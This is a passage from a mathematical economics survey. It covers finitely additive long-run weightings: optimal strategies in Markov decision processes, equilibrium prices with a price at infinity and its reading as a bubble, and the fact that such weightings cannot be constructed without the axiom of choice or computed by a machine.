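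*When Can an Infinite-Stream Evaluation Support Dynamic Programming?* (Xu 2026) determines how many numbers a planner needs to summarize a stream when the weights are summable, the summary must vary continuously with the stream, and the planner may not use the date. The answer is the rank of the infinite matrix whose entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is $w_{i+j}$. The rank is 1 for discounting and 2 for a mixture of two discount factors. It is infinite for the weights $1/((t+1)(t+2))$, so a planner who uses them has to know the date. As Xu points out, a workable recursion does not guarantee an optimal plan. The reform problem, for example, needs only two numbers but has no optimum.

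### When exact optima exist

*Optimal strategies in Markov decision processes with finitely additive evaluations* examines when a finite process has an exactly optimal strategy for a planner who integrates the stream of expected payoffs against a given weighting. When $\lambda = 0$, such a strategy always exists. Backward induction solves the problem for the first $T$ periods, and as $T$ grows, some subsequence of these solutions converges to a strategy that is optimal by continuity. When $\lambda$ is strictly between 0 and 1, an optimal strategy may not exist. The paper's counterexample is of the same kind as the reform, with a planner who can give up one unit once to raise every later payoff from 1 to 1.5.

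The paper is mainly about $\lambda = 1$. It deduces from Neyman's work that, in this case, Blackwell's stationary strategy is exactly optimal under every one of Nakamura's weightings. In the reform problem, that strategy is to reform immediately.

Shift-invariance alone is enough for this conclusion. Let $g(s)$ again be the best long-run average from state $s$. No action raises the expected value of $g$ in the next state, and the best expected total over $n$ periods from $s$ exceeds $n\,g(s)$ by at most some constant $C$. So from a starting state $s_0$, no strategy can average more than $g(s_0) + C/n$ over any window of $n$ periods, however late the window starts. The window averages of Blackwell's strategy converge to $g(s_0)$ uniformly in the starting date. Every Banach limit therefore assigns it the value $g(s_0)$ and assigns no other strategy a higher value.

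Under other purely finitely additive weightings, stationary strategies can fall short of the optimum. The paper's counterexamples all use one process, with stages numbered from 1. At each odd stage the planner chooses whether to receive a reward of 1 now or at the next stage, and receives 0 at the other stage of the pair. Suppose the weighting gives total weight one half to the stages 1, 5, 9, … and one half to 4, 8, 12, …, with zero weight on each single stage. Alternating between the early and the late reward collects 1 at all of these stages, so it is worth 1, which is optimal. A stationary strategy takes the early reward with some fixed probability $q$, and is worth $\tfrac12 q + \tfrac12(1-q) = \tfrac12$ for every $q$.

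For a more intricate weighting, no strategy is optimal. Half of the weight measures frequency among the odd stages. The other half is $\mu_*$, an accumulation point, as $n$ grows, of the measures $\mu_n$, where $\mu_n$ measures frequency among the multiples of $2^n$. Then $\mu_*$ gives weight one to the multiples of $2^n$ for every $n$, although no stage is a multiple of every power of two.

Suppose the planner takes the late reward only when it falls on a multiple of $2^n$. This plan collects everything that $\mu_*$ measures and gives up a share $1/2^{n-1}$ of the odd stages, so its value is $1 - 1/2^n$, which is 0.875 for $n = 3$ and about 0.999 for $n = 10$.

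To get exactly 1, the planner would have to take the early reward at all odd stages except a set of frequency zero. The late rewards would then also have frequency zero, so no $\mu_n$ would give them any weight, nor would $\mu_*$, and the strategy would be worth only $1/2$. Randomising also fails, because the expected rewards in each pair of stages add up to 1 and so cannot both exceed $1/2$. As $n$ grows, the late rewards become rarer and start later, and the strategies converge stage by stage to always taking the early reward. Their values rise towards 1, but the limit strategy is worth only $1/2$.

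## Prices that place value on the infinite future

If people can trade goods for delivery in every future period, a price system assigns a value to each infinite stream of goods. This valuation is linear, and the Yosida-Hewitt decomposition splits it into prices for individual periods and a value placed on the infinite future as a whole.

### Equilibrium prices as measures

The simplest model has one consumption good and finitely many consumers, who trade once, before the first period. Consumer $i$ starts with a bounded stream $W^i$ of the good. A price system is a linear functional $P$ that is non-negative on non-negative streams. Each consumer chooses the best stream that costs no more than $P(W^i)$, and in *equilibrium* the chosen streams add up to the total endowment.

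Let $p_t$ be the price of one unit in period $t$. By Hildebrandt's theorem and the decomposition,

$$P(x) = \sum_t p_t x_t + P_\infty(x),$$

where $P_\infty$ is purely finitely additive. Its total mass, the *price at infinity*, is the limit of what one unit in every period from $n$ onwards costs as $n$ grows. Only relative prices matter, so the masses need not add up to one.

Bewley (1972), in *Existence of equilibria in economies with infinitely many commodities*, proved that an equilibrium of this kind exists. *General Equilibrium, Wariness and Bubbles*, by Araujo, Novinski and Páscoa, restates the theorem. It requires each endowment to stay above some positive level, and preferences to be convex, monotone, continuous in the sup norm and myopic, meaning that consumers neglect distant gains. If consumers also neglect distant losses, their preferences are Mackey continuous and there is an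 equilibrium with countably additive prices.

### Why the price at infinity disappears

The second result follows from cutting off the tails of streams. Suppose a consumer chooses $x$, and let $y$ be any stream the consumer prefers to $x$. Let $y^n$ equal $y$ before period $n$ and zero from then on.

If the consumer neglects distant losses, $y^n$ is still better than $x$ for large $n$. Since $x$ was the best affordable stream, $P(y^n) > P(W)$, where $W$ is this consumer's endowment. But $y^n$ is non-zero in only finitely many periods, so $P_\infty(y^n) = 0$ and its whole cost comes from the dated prices. Hence

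$$\sum_t p_t y_t \;\ge\; P(y^n) \;>\; \sum_t p_t W_t + P_\infty(W).$$

Now let $y$ be $x$ with $\varepsilon$ more in every period. As $\varepsilon$ shrinks to zero, the inequality becomes

$$\sum_t p_t x_t \;\ge\; \sum_t p_t W_t + P_\infty(W).$$

When we add this up over all consumers, the dated sums cancel because total consumption equals the total endowment. The total endowment therefore has a value of at most zero under $P_\infty$. Since that endowment stays above a positive level, $P_\infty$ is zero.

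The argument assumes only that consumers neglect distant losses, but this must be true of every consumer. Araujo and colleagues point out that Prescott and Lucas assumed the tail-cutting property directly in a 1972 note on pricing.

### Wary consumers

Araujo and colleagues call a consumer *wary* who neglects distant gains but not distant losses. Their main example is

$$U(x) = \sum_t \zeta_t\, u(x_t) + \beta \inf_t u(x_t),$$

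with summable weights $\zeta_t > 0$ and $\beta > 0$. This is the lowest discounted utility over all sequences of weights that give each period at least $\zeta_t$ and have total $\sum_t \zeta_t + \beta$. The consumer is unsure how to discount and puts the extra $\beta$ wherever it does most harm. Cutting off a stream's tail lowers the infimum to $u(0)$, however late the cut, so the previous argument fails.

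To see how this creates a price at infinity, let consumption fall steadily towards a level $c$ that it never reaches. A permanent loss of $h$ from period $n$ lowers the infimum of consumption by $h$ for every $n$. A permanent gain of $h$ raises it by $h$ or by $x_{n-1} - c$, whichever is smaller, because the earlier periods eventually become the worst ones. For a fixed $h$ this gain fades as $n$ grows. But prices reflect marginal changes, and for each $n$ a small enough $h$ has its full effect. The marginal value of consumption at infinity is therefore $\beta u'(c)$, and the supporting prices are

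$$P(y) = \sum_t \zeta_t\, u'(x_t)\, y_t + \beta u'(c)\, L(y),$$

where $L$ is the integral against a purely finitely additive weighting.

Araujo, Gama and colleagues (2019), in *Endogenous discounting, wariness, and efficient capital taxation*, allow any set $C$ of summable discount sequences with positive weights and let the consumer use the worst one, so that $U(x) = \inf_{\delta \in C} \sum_t \delta_t u(x_t)$. They prove that, for consumption bounded away from zero, the supporting prices have no purely finitely additive part if

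$$\lim_{n\to\infty}\; \sup_{\delta \in C}\; \sum_{t \ge n} \delta_t\, u'(x_t) = 0 .$$

In other words, the series of discounted marginal utilities converges uniformly over $C$. Changing consumption by a small $h$ in every period from $n$ on changes each discounted sum of utilities by about $h$ times the tail of its series. If these tails are uniformly small, the lowest sum also changes by only a small multiple of $h$, so the price of a permanent unit of consumption starting in period $n$ tends to zero as $n$ grows.

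A price at infinity thus requires non-uniform convergence. The converse is false; it appears in the introduction to the 2019 paper but not in the theorem. A counterexample is the lowest-consumption preferences above, with consumption of 1 in the first period and 2 in every later period. The set $C$ contains sequences that put the extra $\beta$ on arbitrarily late periods, so convergence is not uniform. But a small change in late consumption leaves the infimum at 1, so the price at infinity is zero.

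The same paper considers a consumer who fears a fall in living standards, measured by the lowest average utility up to any date. Each sequence in $C$ then spreads an extra $\beta$ evenly over the first $m$ periods, for some $m$. If consumption converges and no finite date attains the lowest average, the price at infinity is positive and $P_\infty$ is a multiple of one of Nakamura's long-run averages.

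### An impatient and a wary consumer

In one of the examples that Araujo and colleagues construct, an impatient consumer trades with a wary one. Numbering periods from 1, their utilities are

$$U_1(x) = \sum_{t \ge 1} \frac{1}{4^{t-1}}\,\frac{t}{t+1}\sqrt{x_t}, \qquad U_2(x) = \sum_{t \ge 1} \frac{1}{2^{t-1}}\,\frac{t}{t+1}\sqrt{x_t} + 6\inf_t \sqrt{x_t}.$$

Both start with the same endowment, $\tfrac12(1 + 7/4^{t-1})\big(\tfrac{t+1}{t}\big)^2$ in period $t$. In equilibrium the wary consumer has $\big(\tfrac{t+1}{t}\big)^2$, and the impatient one has $7/4^{t-1}$ times as much. The prices are

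$$P(x) = \sum_{t \ge 1} p_t x_t + 3L(x), \qquad p_t = \frac{1}{2^t}\Big(\frac{t}{t+1}\Big)^2,$$

where $L$ is a Banach limit.

| | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Endowment of each consumer | 16 | 3.09 | 1.28 | 0.5 |
| Impatient consumer's consumption | 28 | 3.94 | 0.78 | 0 |
| Wary consumer's consumption | 4 | 2.25 | 1.78 | 1 |
| Dated price $p_t$ | 0.125 | 0.111 | 0.070 | 0 |

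The wary consumer's marginal utility in period $t$ is $p_t$. That consumer's consumption falls towards 1 without reaching it, so the marginal value at infinity is $6 \times \tfrac12 = 3$. The impatient consumer's marginal utilities are $p_t/\sqrt7$, which are proportional to the dated prices.

At the dated prices, the impatient consumer's stream costs 1.5 more than the endowment. The consumer covers the difference by selling half a unit of long-run consumption at a price of 3. Without the price at infinity, the consumer could not afford this stream, so discarding $P_\infty$ would change the equilibrium.

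The impatient consumer's consumption must come arbitrarily close to zero. If it stayed above some $\varepsilon > 0$, the consumer could sell $\varepsilon$ in every period from $n$ onwards and receive at least $3\varepsilon$ however large $n$ is, while the utility lost would tend to zero as $n$ grew.

### The value at infinity as a bubble

Economists usually define a bubble as the excess of an asset's price over its fundamental value, the sum of its discounted future dividends. *The relationship between general equilibrium models with infinite-lived agents and overlapping generations* (2024) gives this definition. Gilles and LeRoy (1992), in *Bubbles and Charges*, identified the fundamental value with the countably additive part of the price system's Yosida-Hewitt decomposition and the bubble with the purely finitely additive part.

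In the example, a share that pays $\big(\tfrac{t+1}{t}\big)^2$ in every period from the second on has dividends worth $\tfrac14 + \tfrac18 + \dots = 0.5$ at the dated prices. The dividends converge to 1, so the part at infinity adds 3. Dividing the total of 3.5 by $p_1 = 0.125$ gives a share price of 28 units of period-1 consumption, of which 4 are fundamental value and 24 are bubble.

Araujo and colleagues show that this is also a bubble in the usual sense when people trade the share period by period. If $q_t$ is its price in period $t$, then $p_t q_t = 3 + 2^{-t}$, so the discounted price tends to 3 instead of zero. *Global Characterization of Equilibria in Tirole's (1985) Model with a Dividend-Paying Asset* (2025) uses a test by Luigi Montrucchio, under which a bubble exists exactly when the ratios of dividend to price have a finite sum. The sum is finite here because the share price eventually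 almost doubles each period while the dividend falls towards 1.

An impatient owner whose consumption stayed above some positive level would sell the share for 28 and give up dividends worth only 4. The wary consumer keeps the share because losing the dividends would lower consumption in the distant future, when it is already close to its lowest level.

### Do such prices mean anything?

Gilles and LeRoy (1993), in *Bubbles as payoffs at infinity*, argue that nothing about a share of stock implies that its value equals the limit of the value of its first $n$ dividends, and that assuming countable additivity rules out bubbles without an economic reason. In their example, a firm earns a constant return equal to the interest rate, pays out a fraction $\gamma$ of its earnings and reinvests the rest. With one unit of capital, the firm is worth 1 for every $\gamma > 0$. At a 5 percent return, half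 of this value comes from dividends more than 139 years away if $\gamma = 0.1$, and more than 1,386 years away if $\gamma = 0.01$. As $\gamma$ tends to zero, the dividend at each date vanishes but the firm's value remains 1, so Gilles and LeRoy treat the limiting firm as one that pays at infinity. The purely finitely additive part in this example belongs to the payoff, not the price system.

Gilles and LeRoy note that payoffs "at infinity" can even arrive within a year, if trading dates fall after 0, 1/2, 3/4, 7/8 of a year and so on. Prices of this kind have practical uses in continuous time. *Bounded topologies on Banach spaces and some of their uses* (2020) points out that Mackey continuity implies that prices have a density, which excludes the singular prices needed for capital charges that are extremely concentrated in time.

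Huang and Werner (1997), in *Valuation Bubbles and Sequential Bubbles*, object that Gilles and LeRoy's definition fits some bubbles but not many familiar ones. Paper money pays no dividend, and any linear valuation assigns zero to a stream of zeros, so a purely finitely additive part cannot explain why money has a positive price. In the standard examples with period-by-period trade, valuation is countably additive. The asset has a bubble because it costs more than another way of obtaining the same dividends, and limits on borrowing stop anyone from profiting from the difference. For continuous-time markets, however, Jarrow, Protter and Shimbo (2007), in *Asset Price Bubbles in Incomplete Markets*, show that the model of bubbles as finitely additive measures is equivalent to its main rival, which uses strict local martingales.

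Eveson and Thijssen (2013) also object, in *Beyond the Horizon*, that no algorithm lets a planner or an auctioneer construct these prices. The choice among them can also change how much each consumer gets. In another example from Araujo and colleagues, two wary consumers have the same utility function, but one has half a unit more than the trend in even periods and a quarter of a unit less in odd ones. The other has the opposite deviations. Each ends up with a fixed share of total consumption in every period. With $u(x) = \sqrt{x}$, $\zeta_t = 1/2^{t-1}$ and $\beta = 1$, the first consumer's share can be anything from about 47 to 57 percent, depending on how much weight $L$ gives to the even periods. A Banach limit gives about 52 percent. The dated prices are the same in each case, so they do not show which equilibrium the market is in.

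### The need for impatience

Wary consumers still neglect distant gains. Without that, there may be no equilibrium at all. Araujo (1985), in *Lack of Pareto Optimal Allocations in Economies with Infinitely Many Commodities*, showed that if preferences need only be continuous in some topology stronger than Mackey's, there may be no Pareto optimum that leaves everyone at least as well off as their endowment does. (An allocation is a *Pareto optimum* if no other feasible one makes someone better off and nobody worse off.)

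Eveson and Thijssen present an example of Araujo's in which two consumers each start with one unit in every period. The first has utility $\sum_{t \ge 1} x_t/2^t$, and the second values a stream by its liminf. If the first consumes everything up to period $n$ and the second everything afterwards, their utilities are $2 - 2/2^n$ and 2. Raising $n$ helps the first consumer without hurting the second, so, as with the endlessly postponed reform, every handover date is worse than the next. Any other allocation that gives the second consumer positive utility leaves the first below 2, so a late enough handover improves on it as well. An equilibrium would have to be a Pareto optimum here, so none exists, even with finitely additive prices.

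This result does not contradict Bewley's theorem, because the liminf depends only on the distant future, so a consumer who maximizes it does not neglect distant gains. According to the 2019 paper by Araujo and colleagues, adding a discounted sum to the infimum restores an equilibrium, but adding it to the liminf might not.

Consumers with Chichilnisky's criterion face the same difficulty. Eveson and Thijssen avoid purely finitely additive measures on all bounded streams by admitting only convergent streams. Prices then take the form $\sum_t p_t x_t + p_\infty \lim x_t$. Their consumers have diminishing marginal utility and give positive weight to each period and to the limit. All Pareto optima are attainable exactly when, for each pair of consumers, the ratio of their weights on period $t$ converges to the ratio of their weights on the limit. They later added that if this condition fails,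 there is no equilibrium, even of a weaker form, in which everyone's consumption stays away from zero.

With geometric discounting, the condition requires consumers to share both the discount factor and the weight at infinity. If their discount factors are 0.95 and 0.9, the ratio of their weights on period $t$ grows without limit as $t$ increases, while the ratio of their weights at infinity stays fixed. If they share a discount factor but not $\lambda$, an efficient division would split every period's goods in one proportion and the limit in another. The allocation could switch from the first proportion to the second at some date, but switching later would always be better.

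## What can be constructed and computed without the axiom of choice

Nobody has written down a purely finitely additive weighting, and both of the usual existence proofs rely on the axiom of choice. As Lauwers points out, this leaves open whether some other method could produce one explicitly, but the main theorem of the 2010 paper rules that out.

### The axiom of choice

The axiom of choice is the assumption that, for any family of non-empty sets, some function picks one element from each. The axiom is unnecessary when there is a rule for picking, such as taking the earliest period from each non-empty set of periods. But suppose we group streams of zeros and ones into classes, putting two streams in the same class if they differ in only finitely many periods. No known rule picks one stream from each class, but the axiom guarantees that a function that does so exists.

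Most mathematics needs only the axiom of dependent choice, which is weaker than the axiom of choice. Suppose every element of a set has at least one permitted successor in the set. The standard Zermelo-Fraenkel axioms of set theory (ZF) imply that there are chains of successors of any finite length. Dependent choice adds that there is an infinite chain. Zame (2007) writes in *Can intergenerational equity be operationalized?* that ZF and dependent choice are enough for all of classical analysis and almost all of formal economics.

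Here, an object is *non-constructible* if ZF and dependent choice do not prove that it exists. One shows this by finding a model in which both hold but no such object exists, much as hyperbolic geometry shows that the parallel postulate does not follow from Euclid's other axioms. Robert Solovay published the most important model of this kind in 1970. In it, every set of real numbers is Lebesgue measurable.

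### Lauwers's theorem

As Lauwers noted in 2009, a 1938 result of Wacław Sierpiński is enough for weightings that take only the values 0 and 1, which correspond to free ultrafilters. Suppose a fair coin toss decides, for each period, whether it belongs to a set. Changing finitely many tosses never changes whether the set is in a given free ultrafilter, so the probability that it is, if defined, must be 0 or 1. But exchanging heads and tails replaces the set with its complement, and exactly one of the two is in the ultrafilter, so the probability must also be 1/2. The ultrafilter is therefore non-measurable and cannot exist in Solovay's model, where every set of reals is measurable.

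This argument doesn't work for every weighting. If a weighting agrees with long-run frequencies, a set chosen by coin tosses weighs 1/2 with probability one, which is no contradiction. Lauwers therefore uses a different kind of irregular set. Frank Ramsey proved in 1928 that if we sort all pairs of periods into two classes, some infinite set of periods has all its pairs in the same class. The same holds for sets of any fixed finite size, but it can fail for infinite sets. A collection $\mathcal{S}$ of infinite sets of periods is *non-Ramsey* if every infinite set of periods has some infinite subsets in $\mathcal{S}$ and some outside it. Adrian Mathias showed in 1977 that Solovay's model contains no such collection.

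Lauwers constructs a non-Ramsey set from any weighting $\mu$ that gives each period zero weight. An infinite set $A = \{n_0 < n_1 < n_2 < \dots\}$ lists the dates on which a stream switches between 0 and 1. The stream is 0 before $n_0$, switches to 1 at $n_0$, back to 0 at $n_1$, and so on. For example, the stream with doubling blocks has switching dates $0, 1, 3, 7, 15, \dots$. Let $v(A)$ be the value of the stream under $\mu$, and let $\mathcal{S}$ contain every $A$ with $v(A) > 1/2$. Then $\mathcal{S}$ is non-Ramsey if every infinite $A$ has an infinite subset $B$ such that exactly one of $A$ and $B$ is in $\mathcal{S}$.

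Removing the date $n_0$ exchanges ones and zeros from $n_0$ onwards, so the value changes from $v(A)$ to $1 - v(A)$. If $v(A) \ne 1/2$, exactly one of these two values exceeds 1/2. For example, a weighting that gives the block stream 1/3 gives it 2/3 after the removal.

If $v(A) = 1/2$, the runs of zeros after $n_0$ also have total weight 1/2. Removing $n_1, n_2, n_5, n_6, \dots$ fills every other run of zeros with ones, starting with the first. Removing $n_3, n_4, n_7, n_8, \dots$ fills the rest. One of these two changes must add at least 1/4, which raises the value to at least 3/4. The remaining dates then form an infinite subset in $\mathcal{S}$, although $A$ is not in $\mathcal{S}$.

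So $\mathcal{S}$ is non-Ramsey, and in Solovay's model no weighting gives every period zero weight. No weighting there has a positive weight at infinity either, because we could subtract the masses of the periods and rescale the remainder, without using choice, to get a weighting that gives every period zero weight. The long-run term in Chichilnisky's criterion and a price at infinity are therefore as non-constructible as a Banach limit. In Solovay's model, the four axioms that turn preferences into a weighting imply monotone continuity, and no preference satisfies them together with finite anonymity.

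Solovay's model requires the assumption that the existence of an *inaccessible cardinal* is consistent with the usual axioms. Such a cardinal is an infinite number so large that those axioms cannot prove it exists. Greinecker and Nielsen (2025), in *Strict Comparisons of Infinite Utility Streams*, note that nobody knows whether a model without non-Ramsey sets can avoid this assumption. They also cite a 1984 result by Saharon Shelah, who constructed, without this assumption, a model in which every set of reals has the *Baire property*, meaning that it differs from an open set only by a countable union of nowhere dense sets.

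Lauwers's conclusion also holds in Shelah's model, by a different argument. Call a family of sets of periods negligible if it is a countable union of nowhere dense families. Every family of sets of periods has the Baire property in this model, so if adding or removing finitely many periods never moves a set into or out of a family, either that family or its complement is negligible. Applying this to the family of sets that weigh more than $q$, for each rational $q$, shows that all sets outside some negligible family have the same weight $c$. Taking complements gives $c = 1 - c$, so $c = 1/2$. But we can split $\mathbb{N}$ into three sets outside the negligible family, and their weights would add up to $3/2$ rather than $1$.

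### Nakamura's open question

Nakamura leaves open whether the axiom of choice is necessary to prove that there are linear valuations between the lower and upper limits of the averages $\mu_T(x)$. Lauwers's theorem settles the question. Let $W$ be such a valuation and, for each set of periods $A$, let

$$\mu(A) = W(1_A).$$

As in the proof of Hildebrandt's theorem, $\mu$ is a weighting. It gives each period weight zero, because a single period's share of the first $T$ periods tends to zero as $T$ grows. The valuation, restricted to streams of zeros and ones, is therefore a purely finitely additive measure, and ZF with dependent choice cannot prove that such a measure exists.

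The same holds if we start from an ordering that satisfies Nakamura's axioms, because $W(x)$ is then the unique constant stream as good as $x$, and finding it involves no choice. However, a valuation of this kind does not require the full axiom. We can take the limit of the averages along a free ultrafilter on $\mathbb{N}$, and the existence of a free ultrafilter does not imply the axiom of choice.

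Full additivity is responsible for this, since the non-linear rules that Nakamura's weaker additivity axiom allows include some with explicit formulas.

### Complete rankings without a formula

Nakamura's valuations violate weak Pareto because they ignore gains that fade to zero. Rankings that respect such gains also cannot be constructed, even if they are not linear. Zame proves that no complete, transitive ranking that satisfies finite anonymity and weak Pareto is measurable.

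Suppose a measurable ranking satisfies finite anonymity and weak Pareto, and two streams are drawn at random, with every utility independent and uniform between 0 and 1. By finite anonymity and a zero-one law, the probability that the first stream is strictly better is 0 or 1. The second stream has the same probability of being strictly better, so both probabilities are 0 and almost all pairs are ties. Some stream $x^*$ is then tied with almost every stream. The streams whose utility in each period $t$ is at most $1 - 1/(t+3)^2$ have probability 2/3, and almost all of them are tied with $x^*$. If we raise their utility in each period $t$ by $1/(2(t+3)^2)$, the new streams also have probability 2/3. But by weak Pareto almost all of the new streams are better than $x^*$, which contradicts its tie with almost every stream.

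No complete, Paretian, finitely anonymous ranking of infinite utility streams exists in Solovay's model, and Zame adds that no explicit description can be proved to define one. Lauwers (2010), in *Ordering infinite utility streams comes at the cost of a non-Ramsey set*, uses a different argument to show that a Paretian, finitely anonymous ranking is either incomplete or has no explicit description. Dubey and Laguzzi (2020), in *Social welfare relations and irregular sets*, show that a complete ranking of this kind requires strictly more choice than a non-measurable set or a non-Ramsey set does.

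Orderings that replace Pareto with a concern for equality are also non-constructible. Serafin (2024), in *On Strongly Equitable Social Welfare Orders Without the Axiom of Choice*, studies finitely anonymous orderings that rank a stream higher when the gap between two generations narrows because the worse-off one gains and the better-off one loses. The existence of such an ordering implies that a non-measurable set exists, but not that a free ultrafilter does.

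Zame also claimed that every finitely anonymous ranking, measurable or not, leaves almost all pairs without a strict preference. Greinecker and Nielsen give a counterexample. They first rank $x$ above $y$ if some finite permutation of $x$ gives every generation at least as much as $y$ and at least one generation more. Edward Szpilrajn's theorem, which uses the axiom of choice, extends this to a complete ranking in which only finite permutations of the same stream are tied. There are countably many finite permutations, so ties have probability zero. Zame's proof adds inner measures in a way that is valid only for measurable sets, so the non-measurability theorem still holds.

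The counterexample ranks streams strictly, but its initial Pareto comparisons cover only a set of pairs with probability zero. Almost every strict preference therefore comes from Szpilrajn's theorem, which gives a planner no way to determine which stream in a pair is better.

### What a machine can compute

Lopez-Wild (2026), in *Computable Bayesian Epistemology*, proves the related theorem that every computable finitely additive probability measure on a countably generated family of sets is countably additive. Here, "computable" means that a Turing machine can read an infinite description of a set and write increasingly accurate rational approximations to its probability. The description lists sets contained in the given set and sets that contain it. On $\mathbb{N}$, every listed set is finite or has a finite complement.

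To see why the theorem holds on $\mathbb{N}$, suppose a machine must find the weight of the set of even periods. It has read only finitely many bounds when it writes its first approximation. For large enough $n$, these bounds also fit the set of even periods up to $n$ and the set of all periods except the odd ones up to $n$. The weights of these two sets differ by the weight of all periods after $n$, which is at least $\lambda$. The machine gives the same approximation for both sets, so it is off by at least $\lambda/2$ for at least one of them.

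Lopez-Wild states the theorem for every countably generated algebra of sets, which is too broad. For example, the finite sets of periods and their complements form such an algebra. The measure that gives 0 to the finite sets and 1 to their complements is merely finitely additive, yet a machine can compute it by running until it finds either a finite upper bound or a lower bound with a finite complement. The theorem therefore requires an algebra that includes sets such as the even periods, as the algebra does for any weighting of all bounded streams.

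A valuation can be constructible without being computable in this sense. The limit of a convergent stream has an explicit definition, but no machine can compute it from the entries alone, because any finite stretch is compatible with any limit. A discounted value, by contrast, can be approximated from finitely many entries. With $\delta = 0.9$ and utilities between 0 and 1, the first 44 entries determine it to within 0.01.

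A planner usually has a formula for a stream instead of a list of entries, and can often, but not always, compute the long-run value from it. If utilities repeat in a cycle, the long-run average is the average over one cycle. But suppose a stream is 0 while a given computer program is running and 1 once it has stopped. Its long-run value is 1 if the program ever stops and 0 otherwise, and Alan Turing proved that no general method can decide which.

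### Can a criterion that nobody can specify guide policy?

Lopez-Wild argues that, because "ought" implies "can", no norm can require merely finitely additive beliefs if no agent with limited powers can have them. In the 2014 survey, Lauwers makes a similar objection about policy: "Only constructible and well defined criteria can take part in the discussions." The objection has force when a planner claims to use one particular long-run weighting. Two planners who each announce a Banach limit cannot check whether they have the same one, and neither can explain to the people affected why it favours one plan over another. Writing the valuation as $\varphi(x)$ doesn't help, because $\varphi$ is as non-constructible as the ranking it represents.

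Many questions have the same answer under every admissible weighting. All of Nakamura's weightings assign a stream its Cesàro average when it has one. Streams with a Cesàro average include convergent streams, periodic streams, and the expected payoffs from any stationary strategy in a finite Markov decision process. Computing these averages does not require the axiom of choice.

How common such agreement is depends on whether we use probability or topology to decide which sets of streams are negligible. If coin tosses determine each entry of a stream of zeros and ones, the stream has a Cesàro average with probability one. But in the topological sense used above for Shelah's model, all streams outside a negligible set have averages that keep swinging between values close to 0 and values close to 1.

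*Uniquely determined uniform probability on the natural numbers* (2014) looks for a stronger notion of uniformity, under which all admissible measures agree on a larger collection of sets. It requires the collection to be closed only under complements and finite disjoint unions. Requiring closure under intersections as well would rule out even the collection of sets that have a long-run frequency. For example, let $B$ contain the even periods during the blocks of ones in the block stream and the odd periods during the blocks of zeros. Both $B$ and the set of even periods have frequency 1/2, but the frequency of their intersection oscillates between about 1/6 and 1/3.

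When the weightings assign different values to a stream, the bounds on those values are still explicit. The liminf of the stream and the liminf of its averages are given by ordinary formulas that make sense even in Solovay's model, where there are no purely finitely additive weightings to take a minimum over.

A planner can also adopt only the comparisons on which all the weightings agree. Stream $x$ is better than $y$ under every one of Nakamura's weightings exactly when

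$$\liminf_{T\to\infty} \mu_T(x-y) > 0 .$$

Zame lists this rule among the explicit but incomplete rankings and credits it to Robert Aumann and Lloyd Shapley. The rule can rank two streams even when their ranges of possible values overlap. For example, the block stream can have any value from 1/3 to 2/3, and adding 0.1 to every period shifts this range to about 0.43 to 0.77. The rule ranks the new stream higher because its value is 0.1 greater under every weighting.

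The shared ranking is incomplete, which Lauwers accepts as the result of taking an unbiased position. Incompleteness seems right for plans that only an arbitrary choice of ultrafilter could separate. The objection therefore defeats the claim to have a complete criterion but does not affect the shared ranking.

### A check for two given plans

To compare plans $x$ and $y$ with dated weights $w_t$ that add up to one and a weight at infinity $\lambda$, a practitioner can work with the difference $d = x - y$:

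1. Confirm that $d$ is bounded and that there is a rule for every period. A forecast that stops at some date says nothing about the long-run term.
2. Compute the dated part, $(1-\lambda)\sum_t w_t d_t$. Stop when the remaining weight times the bound on $|d_t|$ is below the tolerance.
3. Find the lowest and highest long-run values of $d$. For Nakamura's weightings, these are the liminf and limsup of $\mu_T(d)$. For all Banach limits, use the lowest and highest long-run window averages, and if the only requirement is zero mass on each period, use the liminf and limsup of $d$ itself. This step needs a proof about the stream, since a simulation covers only finitely many periods.
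4. Multiply both long-run values by $\lambda$ and add the dated part to each. If both totals are positive, $x$ is better under every admissible weighting. If both are negative, $y$ is better. If one is negative and the other positive, the ranking depends on which weighting one chooses.

The earlier plan C gives 12 in the block stream's blocks of ones and 5 in its blocks of zeros, and plan D gives 8.5 in every period. With $\delta = 0.95$, the discounted value of the difference is about 0.045. Its long-run value ranges from about $-1.17$ to $1.17$ across Nakamura's weightings. With $\lambda = 0.25$, the lowest and highest totals are about $-0.26$ and $0.33$, which have opposite signs, so the check does not rank the plans.

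If D gave 8.2 instead, the totals would be about 0.04 and 0.63, and C would be better under all of these weightings. With D at 8.5, C is better under all of them only if $\lambda$ is below about 0.037. A planner who has to choose at a higher $\lambda$ can state a rule in advance, such as choosing the plan with the higher worst-case value, which is D at $\lambda = 0.25$.
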